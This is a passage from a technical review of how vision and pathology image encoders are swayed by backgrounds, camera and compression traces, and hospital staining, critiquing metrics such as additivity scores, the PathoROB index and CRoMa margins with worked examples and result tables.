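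This test is very demanding because the distractor shows the same kind of object as the anchor, on an exact copy of its background. An encoder that recognised cups perfectly but could not tell one cup from another would also score about 50%. The test suits checking edited pictures, in which the background often stays the same. A search through ordinary photographs would not find such a close background match, so the test does not show that a photograph of a cow on a beach will have dogs on other beaches as its neighbours.

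Whether SigLIP 2 favours object or background in this test also depends on how the distractors were made. Three of the generators produced distractors at two resolutions. SigLIP 2's pairwise accuracy was between 51% and 59% with the 512-pixel distractors and between 32% and 46% with the higher-resolution ones, although the encoder received all the pictures at the same size. The higher-resolution inpainting may simply be more convincing.

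Cvejic and colleagues also used an older dataset in which the distractor is the same object with one part changed, such as the toe cap of a boot. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 failed on every object. This is weaker evidence about background, because the distractor also keeps most of the object. Even with the background removed, SigLIP 2 passed on only 6% of the objects.

### What an additivity score can show

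Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, asked how an encoder combines an object and its background into one embedding. They pasted random objects from MS-COCO onto random scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs of places. This gave 300,000 composites. For each one they embedded the object alone (vₐ), the background alone (v_b) and the composite (vₐb), all scaled to length 1, and computed

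S = cos(vₐb, vₐ + v_b).

A value of 1 means that the embedding of the composite points in the same direction as the sum of the other two. Among ViT-B/16 encoders, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. MAE and two supervised encoders scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that background remains strongly encoded in image-text models, and that this may explain their background-related mistakes.

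A high S can arise without any special relation between a composite and its parts. Suppose that every pair of pictures, related or not, has the same cosine similarity c. The product of vₐb with the sum is then 2c, and the length of the sum is √(2 + 2c), so

S = 2c / √(2 + 2c).

At c = 0.8 this is 1.6/1.897 = 0.84, higher than CLIP's score. An encoder could reach SigLIP 2's score of 0.91 if all pairs had a similarity of 0.88, CLIP's 0.82 with a similarity of 0.77, and DINOv2's 0.66 with a similarity of 0.59. Differences in S between encoders could therefore reflect how similar each encoder's embeddings are to one another overall. Zaazou and Thomas do not subtract such a baseline for images, although they mention elsewhere that image embeddings from these models occupy a narrow cone.

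They also tested text encoders, using pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp" instead of pictures. For these tests they do report the average similarity between the two words, which allows a rough correction.

| Text encoder | Similarity of the two words | S | S expected from that similarity alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
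| SigLIP 2 (ViT-B/16) | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

Word2Vec and BERT are language models trained without images. The correction assumes that a phrase is no more similar to its own words than the words are to each other. It leaves clear evidence of additivity in the image-text models, but it reverses the order of CLIP and SigLIP 2 and makes both look much less like Word2Vec. The image scores need a similar check. A tester could compare each composite with the sum for its own object and background and with the sum for an unrelated object and background. Only the difference between the two scores would reflect the contents of the composite.

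Even perfect additivity would not show that background determines the neighbours. Suppose an embedding is exactly the sum of an animal vector and a place vector, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Let the cosine similarity be 0.6 between cow and dog, and 0.2 between beach and pasture. A cow on a beach then has a similarity of (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 to a cow in a pasture and (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 to a dog on a beach, so its nearest neighbour shares the background. If the two starting values are swapped, the nearest neighbour shares the animal instead, although S is 1 in both cases.

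The published scores fit this reasoning. SigLIP 2 had the highest S of the three encoders, yet background misled it the least in the tests by Cvejic and colleagues. Background misled CLIP the most, but CLIP's S was between those of SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. The larger models that Zaazou and Thomas tested ranked in the same order by S, so the difference in model size between the two studies is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

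### Birds on land and water

More direct evidence on background comes from Waterbirds, a widely used dataset made by pasting birds cut out of CUB photographs onto scenes from Places365. A classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the usual training set, 95% of the birds have a background that matches their type. Zaazou and Thomas also use a version in which all of them do. The test set contains all four combinations of bird and background.

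Waterbirds is mainly a test of classifiers, but its test set also suits neighbour counts. If all four groups are the same size, a waterbird on water has as many SO candidates (waterbirds on land) as OS candidates (landbirds on water), so 0.5 is a neutral PathoROB index. But the semantic label covers birds as different as ducks and gulls, so an encoder that separates species well may still place some waterbirds near landbirds of similar shape.

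Zaazou and Thomas drew UMAP maps of CLIP embeddings while working on a training method that makes encoders ignore backgrounds. They describe the images on the map of whole scenes as grouped first by background and then, within each background, by bird class. "Bird class" probably means waterbird or landbird, not species.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. If the map has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, most pictures have SS neighbours, so the claim that background comes first depends on which groups lie next to each other. A UMAP map does not show this reliably. Counting SO and OS neighbours in the full embeddings would test the claim directly.

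They also measured how far the embeddings move when only the background changes. For the same birds on land (A) and on water (B), the Background Sensitivity Index is

BSI = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(σ_A² + σ_B²),

where μ is the average embedding of a set and σ² its variance. They calculated the index separately for landbirds and waterbirds and took the average, which was 30.4 for CLIP and 36.8 for SigLIP 2. Since the birds are the same in both sets, the background must cause the shift.

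The shift may not be 30 times the spread of the pictures, because the formula does not specify whether to sum or average the variance over the entries of the embedding. For an embedding with 512 entries, the choice changes the index by a factor of √512, or about 23. The index is therefore better for comparing encoders with embeddings of similar length than as an absolute measure. It also has no counterpart for the bird, but a tester could calculate one for landbirds and waterbirds on a fixed background and check which of the two indices is larger.

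### Animals in unusual places

Encoders may respond to background differently in composites than in ordinary photographs. CounterAnimal was designed to test the effect of background in natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears against a common background and an uncommon one, such as ice and grass for polar bears. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, describe the two halves as "easy" and "hard" sets based on CLIP's accuracy. CLIP's mistakes helped to define the hard set, so its lower accuracy there is partly a result of the selection.

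Agarwal and colleagues investigated how many of the mistakes came from background. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and their method uses k-means to group the patch embeddings into clusters, so that one cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it. The method then stops the network from using each cluster in turn and measures how much the image's similarity to the text label falls. The larger the drop, the more important the cluster. If the important regions lie mainly outside the animal's outline, the method counts the mistake as driven by background.

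CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background caused 6.23% of the mistakes in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. These mistakes amount to about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point difference in error rate between the sets. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of all mistakes on CounterAnimal. Flamingo poses also differed between the sets.

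Background may matter more than these figures suggest. When an animal looks like either of two species, the setting could determine the classification even if the animal's own patches matter most. The method also measures similarity between a picture and a text label, not between two pictures. Two photographs of forests have many features in common, whereas the word "jaguar" does not refer to a forest. Li and colleagues found a comparable difference for style, which CLIP identified far more often from written descriptions than from the nearest picture. So even if background causes only a small share of mistakes, an image's nearest neighbours could still mostly share its background.

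Agarwal and colleagues created COVAR to vary backgrounds more systematically. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The share of mistakes driven by background was 15.6%, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The editing model may also have altered the objects or made them look less natural, so background may not explain the whole drop.

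Varying the object's apparent size again raised the share of mistakes driven by background, from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. A smaller object covers fewer patches and leaves more for the background. In a neighbour test, objects should therefore be about the same size in the SO and OS candidates. Otherwise, an encoder could seem to follow background only because the cows on beaches were photographed from further away.

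### How unusual the background is

Bersch and colleagues measured how unusual an object is against a background instead of dividing backgrounds into usual and unusual ones. A dog on a beach and a dog on a coral reef, for example, are both unusual, but to different degrees. An ImageNet classifier has a vector for each class it can predict, and related classes tend to have similar vectors. The researchers averaged the distances between these vectors over ten classifiers, then ranked objects for each background by their distance from the class that originally appeared against it.

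All 35 models were less accurate when the object and background were less similar, with accuracy falling by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairs to the least similar. The drop remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position, for individual objects and backgrounds, and, in a separate sample, for visible edges. Pasting alone cannot explain the difference, because the most and least similar pairs are all composites.

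Natural scenes usually made distant objects harder to recognise, but some backgrounds made them easier, more often places built or used by people. Accuracy did not show the same steady decline when distance was measured with CLIP's text embeddings or with WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. The result therefore applies to distance as classifiers represent it, which may not match what people consider out of place. Bersch and colleagues measured accuracy, not neighbours, but the results of a neighbour test would probably also depend on which pairs of object and background it included. A test made up only of very strange pairs could mislead readers about how an encoder handles a less strange one, such as a cow on a beach.

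Their study also suggests where information about the object can be lost. In some composites that a supervised ViT-B/16 misclassified, many patches indicated the correct object, but the summary vector for the whole image did not. In these cases, a measure of how close the summary vector was to the correct class fell from about 48% to 23% in the last layer, while the evidence in the patches grew stronger. The correct class was still among the top five predictions 98.7% of the time.

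Something similar may happen in SigLIP 2. Cvejic and colleagues kept its main network frozen and retrained only the small part that combines the patches into one vector. The sample success rate on their matched backgrounds rose from 30.7% to 99.2%, so the patches must have contained enough information to tell the objects apart, although the original summary vectors often placed pictures with the same background closer together. The improvement came from training on many distractors of the same type, so it does not show that a simple average of the patches would work as well. Testers can check this by counting SO and OS neighbours for the summary vector and for the average of the patches.

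## Traces of cameras and image files

JPEG compression and the choice of camera leave marks in a picture's pixels that, unlike a beach background or pencil strokes, are often too faint for a viewer to notice. Ramos and colleagues tested whether such marks affect the embeddings of 47 encoders. They distinguish processing parameters, which someone can change after taking the photograph, from acquisition parameters, such as the camera model and its settings. Cameras record these settings in the image file as Exif data, but the encoders received only the pixels.

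### Reading a file's history from its embedding

To test for traces of the processing parameters, Ramos and colleagues altered pictures from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labelled by species. They picked each training picture's version at random, so it could not depend on what the picture showed. They then trained a linear probe to identify the version from the frozen embedding.

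| Parameter | Versions | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | three quality levels, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | none, moderate or strong | 33.3% |
| Resizing | original size, or width and height halved or doubled | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | four ways of computing new pixels when resizing by up to 20% | 25% |

On ImageNet, the best image-text encoders exceeded 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, though the best encoders still did much better than guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally had the lowest scores.

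A camera can't be assigned to a photograph after it is taken, so to study acquisition parameters, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif data, accepting at most ten per photographer per month. *FlickrExif*, the published description of this dataset, warns that content and camera settings may still be related. Night photographs, for example, often have a high ISO value (the camera's sensitivity to light), so a probe could predict the ISO value by recognising that a photograph was taken at night.

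To reduce this problem, Ramos and colleagues covered the centre of every picture before embedding it, leaving only a thin border. In the version presented at the ICCV 2025 conference, they masked 90% of each picture before the encoder's usual cropping. In the corrected version, they resized and cropped the pictures in the same way for all encoders and then masked 95%, which they describe as equivalent to the earlier 90%.

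The order of masking and cropping matters because cropping can remove the border that the mask left visible. If the mask has the same proportions as the picture, covering 90% of the area means covering √0.9 = 94.9% of the width and height. A common setting shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, or 87.5%, so the encoder would receive only the mask.

This may partly explain why the results changed. In a blog post about the conference version, Ramos and colleagues wrote that the self-supervised encoders performed close to chance on acquisition parameters. In the corrected version, encoders from all three families do well above chance, the gaps between families are narrower, and self-supervised encoders have the best scores for some parameters. Every image-text encoder identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, while no self-supervised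 encoder reached 30%. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11.1% of the time.

Accuracy rose when less of the picture was masked. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign that content helps to predict camera settings, but the evidence is ambiguous because a larger visible area also contains more of the camera's own traces.

### Phones and cameras among the neighbours

The team then counted neighbours in the Flickr photographs, this time without masks. The nuisance label was the camera type, either a phone or another kind of camera. The table gives the average share of neighbours with the same camera type as the anchor.

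| Encoder | Family | 10 nearest | 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | image-text | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | image-text | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | self-supervised | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | supervised | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | self-supervised | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | supervised | 53.1% | 52.4% |

The chance level for the neighbour counts depends on what share of the pictures came from phones, which Ramos and colleagues do not report. They give a baseline of 50% for the linear probe, which they tested on equal numbers of both types. With 70% of one type and 30% of the other, chance would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and most of the encoders in the table would be at or below it. That seems unlikely, because an encoder should not fall much below chance. The lowest value in the table, 52.4%, therefore suggests that chance is between 50% and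 about 52%. That would put DINOv2 only a few percentage points above chance and CLIP almost 20 points above it.

CLIP's neighbours therefore share a camera type more often than expected by chance, but this does not prove that the camera is why they are neighbours. People may use phones for meals and friends, and a separate camera with a long lens for birds and football matches. An encoder that grouped pictures purely by subject would then also group them by camera type. *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up study by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), found such patterns in about 40 million captioned web images with Exif data. For instance, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

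Individual photographers could add to the effect, as individual artists did in Ashton's test of painting styles. For the linear probe, Ramos and colleagues made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test data. They don't describe a similar precaution for the neighbour counts.

### The same scene with two cameras

PairCams, a second dataset from the same team, removes the difference in subject. It has 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a modern phone and the other on an older digital camera. The photographers used no flash and left exposure and white balance on automatic.

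Each search starts from one photograph and looks for its twin, the picture of the same scene from the other camera type. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the twin ranks first. Ramos and colleagues ran the searches with two sets of wrong candidates:

- **Different:** the wrong candidates come from the other camera type, like the twin. They share neither the scene nor the camera type with the query (OO).
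- **Same:** the wrong candidates come from the query's own camera type, so they are same-nuisance distractors (OS). The twin is the only cross-nuisance match (SO).

All 47 encoders had higher recall when the wrong candidates came from the other camera type. An encoder that ignored the camera would have the same recall either way. The gap was largest for image-text encoders, where recall could fall from nearly perfect to below 0.85, and smallest for self-supervised encoders.

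Every scene exists in both versions, so differences in what people photograph with each device cannot explain this result. In the worst of these cases, more than 15% of searches ranked a different scene from the same camera type above an almost identical picture from the other type. Most searches still succeeded, but they had an unusually close match to find. A preference for the same camera type could change the first result more often when the best available match is less close, such as another dog in another park.

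PairCams does not show which property of the cameras matters. Almost all the phones date from 2018 or later and the cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the two groups differ in age, lens, sensor and built-in processing. The groups also do not divide exactly into phones and cameras. Ramos and colleagues list 740 pictures from phones and 720 from cameras, and the two halves are equal only if the ten pictures from a 2013 Motorola phone count as the older type. Some differences between twins may also be visible, for example in colour or in the detail of dark areas.

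### Five ways to distribute the same alteration

Processing parameters allow a more precise test, because the tester can choose which pictures share a version. Ramos and colleagues used a k-NN probe to predict the class of each test picture from its ten nearest training pictures on ImageNet, or from the single nearest one on iNaturalist. They changed how the training pictures were processed. In the table, the test picture always has version A, and B is another version of the same parameter, such as a lower JPEG quality.

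| Set-up | Training pictures of the same class | Training pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| All-same (baseline) | A | A |
| All-diff | B | B |
| Pos-same | A | B |
| Neg-same | B | A |
| Uniform | random version | random version |

For some parameters and encoders, accuracy differed considerably between pos-same and neg-same. All-diff and uniform usually stayed only slightly below the baseline.

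A simplified example shows why. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.70 to the nearest training dog and 0.66 to the nearest training cat, and that sharing a JPEG version adds 0.05. In all-same, both similarities rise by 0.05, and in all-diff, neither changes, so the training dog is closer by 0.04 in both cases. In pos-same, only the similarity to the dog rises, and the margin grows to 0.09. In neg-same, only the similarity to the cat rises, and the cat becomes the nearest neighbour, at 0.71 against 0.70.

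The Uniform set-up gives the bonus to a random share of each class, which is about one in six pictures for JPEG compression. Dogs and cats receive it equally often, so on average it favours neither. The encoder is equally sensitive to compression in all five set-ups, so the harm depends on whether compression is distributed differently across the classes.

According to Ramos and colleagues, robustness studies commonly use something like all-diff, in which every test picture has an alteration that the training pictures lack. An encoder can pass such a test and still make many mistakes in neg-same. A tester with a new collection should therefore first tabulate file format, image size and camera against the semantic labels. If all the pictures of one bird species come from a single website that compresses its files heavily, for example, these properties are far from evenly distributed across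 the labels.

Compression had the largest effect overall, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, mainly ConvNeXt models. In one example with an image-text ConvNeXt, four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours had the right class in the baseline, eight in pos-same and two in neg-same.

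Pos-same and neg-same are deliberately extreme. Each test picture needs its own training set, in which the picture's class has one version and all other classes have another. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial and call it a corner case that could arise for a particular picture. They consider the uniform setting more realistic. The gap between pos-same and neg-same is therefore better for comparing encoders than for predicting how many mistakes a working system will make.

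### Why some encoders keep these traces

Unlike image-text training, self-supervised training usually alters pictures heavily, which could teach an encoder to ignore small differences in pixels. To test whether this matters, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without the random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring used in DINOv2's training. They did this both from scratch and starting from an already trained model.

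When models were trained with the alterations, a probe identified the processing version much less accurately, and processing affected k-NN predictions much less. Traces of the camera also became harder to decode, but this effect was smaller and less consistent. The models in each comparison differed only in the alterations, so this is good evidence that such training reduces sensitivity to processing. The comparisons did not test cropping or the other geometric changes that self-supervised methods also use.

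The lack of heavy alterations in training cannot be the whole explanation either. Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP is also trained without them, yet its embeddings contain less information about properties such as JPEG compression than those of other image-text encoders. They say they cannot identify the source of the problem definitively, because retraining large encoders is expensive and companies often keep their training data and methods private. They also propose no specific remedy.

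In the follow-up study, Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders also learn these traces because the traces help predict the labels or captions in the training data. To test this, they saved ImageNet in 22 JPEG versions and assigned one version to each class. They then trained networks on datasets in which a chosen share of the pictures had their class's version and the rest had a random one.

As this share grew, a probe could decode the compression more accurately, and the gap between pos-same and neg-same widened. With a strong link, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training set, because the networks had learned compression as a shortcut. Their embeddings also contained more information about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the experiment had linked only compression to the classes.

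The artificial links were mostly much stronger than the natural ones. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), Stojnić and colleagues measured 0.047 between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet, while the artificial links went up to 1. For camera settings they stayed closer to real data, selecting three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures in which the association between caption topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) or 0.396. CLIP-type models trained on the set with the strongest association had the largest gap on PairCams, and those trained on the set with the weakest tended to have the smallest.

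The two causes are compatible, because a link between compression and class makes the trace useful in training, and blurring or recolouring makes it harder to use. Stojnić and colleagues also tested a supervised network trained on ordinary ImageNet. Adding the three colour alterations reduced the gap for compression from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, for resizing from 4.2 to 1.8 and for camera type from 3.5 to 1.6. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%.

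Self-supervised encoders have no labels to predict, but camera and file traces can still help them match two crops of one photograph, as a shared background can. Stojnić and colleagues give this as the reason the DINO family is less sensitive to these traces than other encoders, but still somewhat sensitive.

These traces are useful for some tasks. Frozen CLIP embeddings separate photographs from generated pictures well, and both studies suggest that sensitivity to faint pixel patterns is part of the reason. In support of this, Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class detected generated pictures better than the network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

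## Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathology slides can carry more visible traces of their origin than photographs do, because a hospital alters the tissue before scanning it. Staff preserve the tissue in chemicals, cut it into thin slices and stain them, usually with two dyes that colour cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. According to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners can all add substantial variation unrelated to biology. For example, Grisi and colleagues show sample tiles from Camelyon in which one hospital's tiles are much more purple than the other's.

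If an encoder places tiles from one hospital close together, the cause could be the dye, the scanner, the tissue preparation or the patients, since hospitals treat different populations. Even if testers use equal numbers of tumour tiles from two hospitals, one hospital's tumours may be more advanced, so part of its signature may come from biological differences.

Pathology has the most developed neighbour tests, probably for several reasons. Archives often record both the diagnosis and the hospital, so testers get both labels without extra work. One slide yields many tiles, which makes it easier to fill every combination of tissue and hospital. Many pathology encoders are publicly available, and testing them matters because an encoder that follows the hospital could contribute to a wrong diagnosis.

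### Ten encoders, five cancers and five hospitals

In January 2025, de Jong and colleagues compared ten pathology encoders on tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples from many institutions. The tiles covered five cancer types, each from a different organ (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach). An encoder could therefore match the cancer type by recognising the organ, which should be easier than distinguishing two cancers of the same organ.

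For each neighbour rank, they plotted how often the neighbour shared the anchor's cancer type and how often it shared the hospital. Over the 200 closest neighbours, the hospital had the stronger influence for every encoder except Virchow2. Virchow2 was also the only encoder with more cancer matches than hospital matches at k = 50, with a ratio of 1.2. The ratio was 0.93 for the original Virchow and UNI2-h, 0.88 for UNI, 0.84 for Phikon and 0.74 for Phikon-v2. Virchow2 and UNI2-h therefore did better than their predecessors, but Phikon-v2 did worse than Phikon.

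The paper does not mention excluding tiles from the anchor's own slide when finding neighbours. Each slide supplied ten tiles, so up to nine of the 50 neighbours could come from the anchor's slide. Like all SS neighbours, these tiles pull the ratio towards 1 but never past it, so the encoders may differ more than their ratios do.

The hospital was easy to decode even from Virchow2. A linear probe on its summary vector identified the hospital for 95.7% of tiles and the cancer type for 78.6%. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 99.3% and 83.0%. De Jong and colleagues also tested a smaller network designed for robustness. The probe identified the hospital for 69.2% of tiles and the cancer type for 48.6%, so this network's embeddings contained less information about both.

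They also looked at tiles that a k-NN probe assigned to the wrong cancer type. For breast and colon cancer, which all five hospitals supplied, 20% of the neighbours that caused a mistake should come from the misclassified tile's hospital if the hospital has no influence. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital more than 95% of the time.

### The PathoROB datasets

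It is unclear how far results from a single set of hospitals and cancers generalise. PathoROB is much broader, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Kömen and colleagues count four datasets in it in their preprint, while *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* counts three, presumably because two of the four are different selections from TCGA. Grisi and colleagues give the composition of the sets used for neighbour scores.

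| Dataset | Content labels | Hospitals or cohorts | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | tumour or normal tissue in lymph nodes | 2 | 20,400 |
| TCGA-4x4 | 4 cancer types | 4 | 5,760 |
| TCGA-2x2 | 21 cancer types | 26 | 112,800, counting repeats |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 6 types of oesophageal tissue | 3 | 9,000 |

TCGA-2x2 handles gaps in the archive by dividing the test into 94 small comparisons, so no hospital has to supply all 21 cancer types. Each comparison uses two cancer types from the same two hospitals, with 300 tiles for each combination of cancer type and hospital. Every anchor therefore has as many cross-nuisance matches (SO) as same-nuisance distractors (OS).

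Kömen and colleagues found weaknesses in all 20 encoders they tested, and large differences between them.

### Twenty encoders on Camelyon

In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues published their own comparison of 20 pathology encoders on PathoROB's data. On Camelyon, a k-NN probe predicted the tissue class with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 and the hospital with 0.91 to 1.00, where chance is 0.50 for both. The PathoROB index, the share of SO among SO and OS neighbours, varied much more, from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. The table shows ten of the pathology encoders and, as a control, DINOv2-B, a general encoder trained on natural images.

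| Encoder | Tissue accuracy, Camelyon | Hospital accuracy, Camelyon | Index, Camelyon | Index, TCGA-4x4 | Index, Tolkach-ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.757 | 0.960 |
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.954 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.952 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.801 | 0.951 |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.711 | 0.916 |
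| Midnight-12k | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.478 | 0.898 | 0.943 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | 0.673 | 0.880 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.550 | 0.741 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.577 | 0.624 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.577 | 0.772 |
| DINOv2-B (control) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.876 |

A probe using Phikon's nearest neighbours predicts the tissue correctly 95.5% of the time, but Phikon's index is almost zero. This is because most of the neighbours are SS (same tissue, same hospital), which raise the probe's accuracy but do not count towards the index. For 83% of tiles, none of the 11 nearest neighbours was SO (same tissue, other hospital) or OS (other tissue, same hospital). Among the other tiles, 98.4% had OS neighbours and no SO neighbours. So when a Phikon neighbour shares only one label with the anchor, that label is almost always the hospital.

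DINOv2-B scored 0.561 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on pathology slides can therefore increase the hospital's influence relative to tissue. One possible reason is that self-supervised encoders can match two crops of the same slide by their staining. But DINOv2-B also recognised tissue less accurately than any of the 20. On TCGA-4x4, its index was higher than only one pathology encoder's, so its Camelyon score is not a reason to prefer it in general.

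Captions seem to have helped some encoders. CONCHv1.5 started from UNI's weights and then trained on 1.26 million pairs of images and captions. Its index on Camelyon is 0.774, against 0.108 for UNI. The extra training also added new images, so captions may not explain the whole gain, but they probably describe the tissue more often than the hospital that stained it. In the camera tests by Ramos and colleagues, by contrast, image-text encoders were the most sensitive family. Caption training does not guarantee a high index in pathology either, since MUSK, another image-text encoder, scored only 0.366 on Camelyon.

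Training data size is an imperfect guide to an encoder's robustness. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the two. But Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, had the lowest median CRoMa margin on Camelyon (−0.44), while CONCH, trained on about 21,400, tied for the highest (0.20).

### The images that averages hide

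CRoMa gives each image its own margin, which is negative when OS neighbours are closer than SO neighbours. Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median margin on Camelyon. But the average margin of the worst tenth of images was negative for every encoder, from −0.07 for GenBio-PathFM to −0.66 for Hibou-L. This average was also negative for every encoder on TCGA-4x4 and Tolkach-ESCA.

This holds for the average of the worst tenth, but not for every image in it. Only 9.2% of GenBio-PathFM's tiles on Camelyon had margins at or below zero, so a few tiles in its worst tenth were still closer to the right tissue from the other hospital.

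Midnight-12k had a slightly higher median margin than H-optimus-1, 0.11 against 0.08. But 35.4% of its tiles had margins at or below zero, compared with 21.9% for H-optimus-1, and the worst tenth of its tiles averaged −0.35, compared with −0.14.

A negative margin can arise without any influence from the hospital, although Grisi and colleagues describe images with negative margins as dominated by it. If a tile labelled as tumour shows mostly normal tissue, normal tiles from both hospitals will be closer to it than tumour tiles from either, which makes its margin negative. A tester could separate the two causes by checking whether normal tiles from the anchor's hospital are closer than normal tiles from the other hospital. Tiles like this could explain part of GenBio-PathFM's 9.2%, but they cannot explain Hibou-L's result, because 99.3% of its tiles had margins at or below zero even though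 the probe recognised the tissue 97% of the time.

### How far rankings carry over

The encoders ranked fairly similarly across datasets. Their rankings by median margin had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between any two of Camelyon, TCGA-4x4 and Tolkach-ESCA. CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and GenBio-PathFM were in the top five on all three. Virchow2 ranked first on Camelyon, fifth on TCGA-4x4 and seventh on Tolkach-ESCA.

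The scores themselves changed much more. Phikon's index was 0.009 on Camelyon, 0.577 on TCGA-4x4 and 0.772 on Tolkach-ESCA. Only one encoder had a negative median margin on TCGA-4x4, and none did on Tolkach-ESCA, even though the larger number of OS candidates there pushes margins down. The Camelyon hospitals may produce more distinct slides, and tumour and normal tissue within one organ may differ less than cancers of different organs do. The neighbour lists were also longer on the other datasets, which affects the index but not the margin.

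Even two selections from the same archive can lead to opposite conclusions. Eight of the encoders that de Jong and colleagues found to follow the hospital more than the cancer type had an index above 0.5 on TCGA-4x4, meaning they followed the cancer type more. Both datasets have about equal numbers of SO and OS candidates overall, so unequal groups do not explain the reversal. The tests used different hospitals, cancer types and lengths of neighbour list, any of which could matter. A claim that an encoder follows the hospital more than the cancer type should therefore include the dataset's name.

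Midnight-12k's rank varied the most across datasets. By median margin, it ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on TCGA-4x4 (0.40, against 0.16 for the runner-up) and Tolkach-ESCA (0.58). It was trained only on TCGA slides, so its training data may have included the TCGA-4x4 images.

Grisi and colleagues tested this explanation on a larger set of oesophageal tiles, 13,800 from outside TCGA and 2,500 from TCGA. Midnight-12k's median margin was 0.60 on the outside tiles and 0.82 on the TCGA tiles, so its ratio of OS to SO distances was 2.5 times as high on the TCGA tiles, at about 10 compared with 4. The ratio was also higher on the TCGA tiles for the other pathology encoders, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.47, and for DINOv2-B, by a factor of 1.21. The TCGA tiles therefore seem to be somewhat easier for every encoder.

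Training on TCGA does not by itself produce such a large increase. Phikon was also trained only on TCGA, but its ratio grew by a factor of just 1.35. Midnight-12k also had the highest margin on the tiles from outside TCGA, where CONCH came second with 0.44. These numbers fit Grisi and colleagues' conclusion that the overlap increases Midnight-12k's advantage but does not create it.

### Whole slides

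Pathologists diagnose from whole slides, and some encoders combine the tiles of a slide into one embedding. Grisi and colleagues tested four such encoders on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, with 250 slides for each combination of hospital and diagnosis (benign or cancer).

| Slide encoder | Cancer accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median margin | Margins at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
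| PRISM | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.26 | 28.8% |
| MOOZY | 0.971 | 0.995 | −0.02 | 53.5% |
| TITAN | 0.915 | 1.000 | −0.30 | 89.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.716 | 0.995 | −0.41 | 99.0% |

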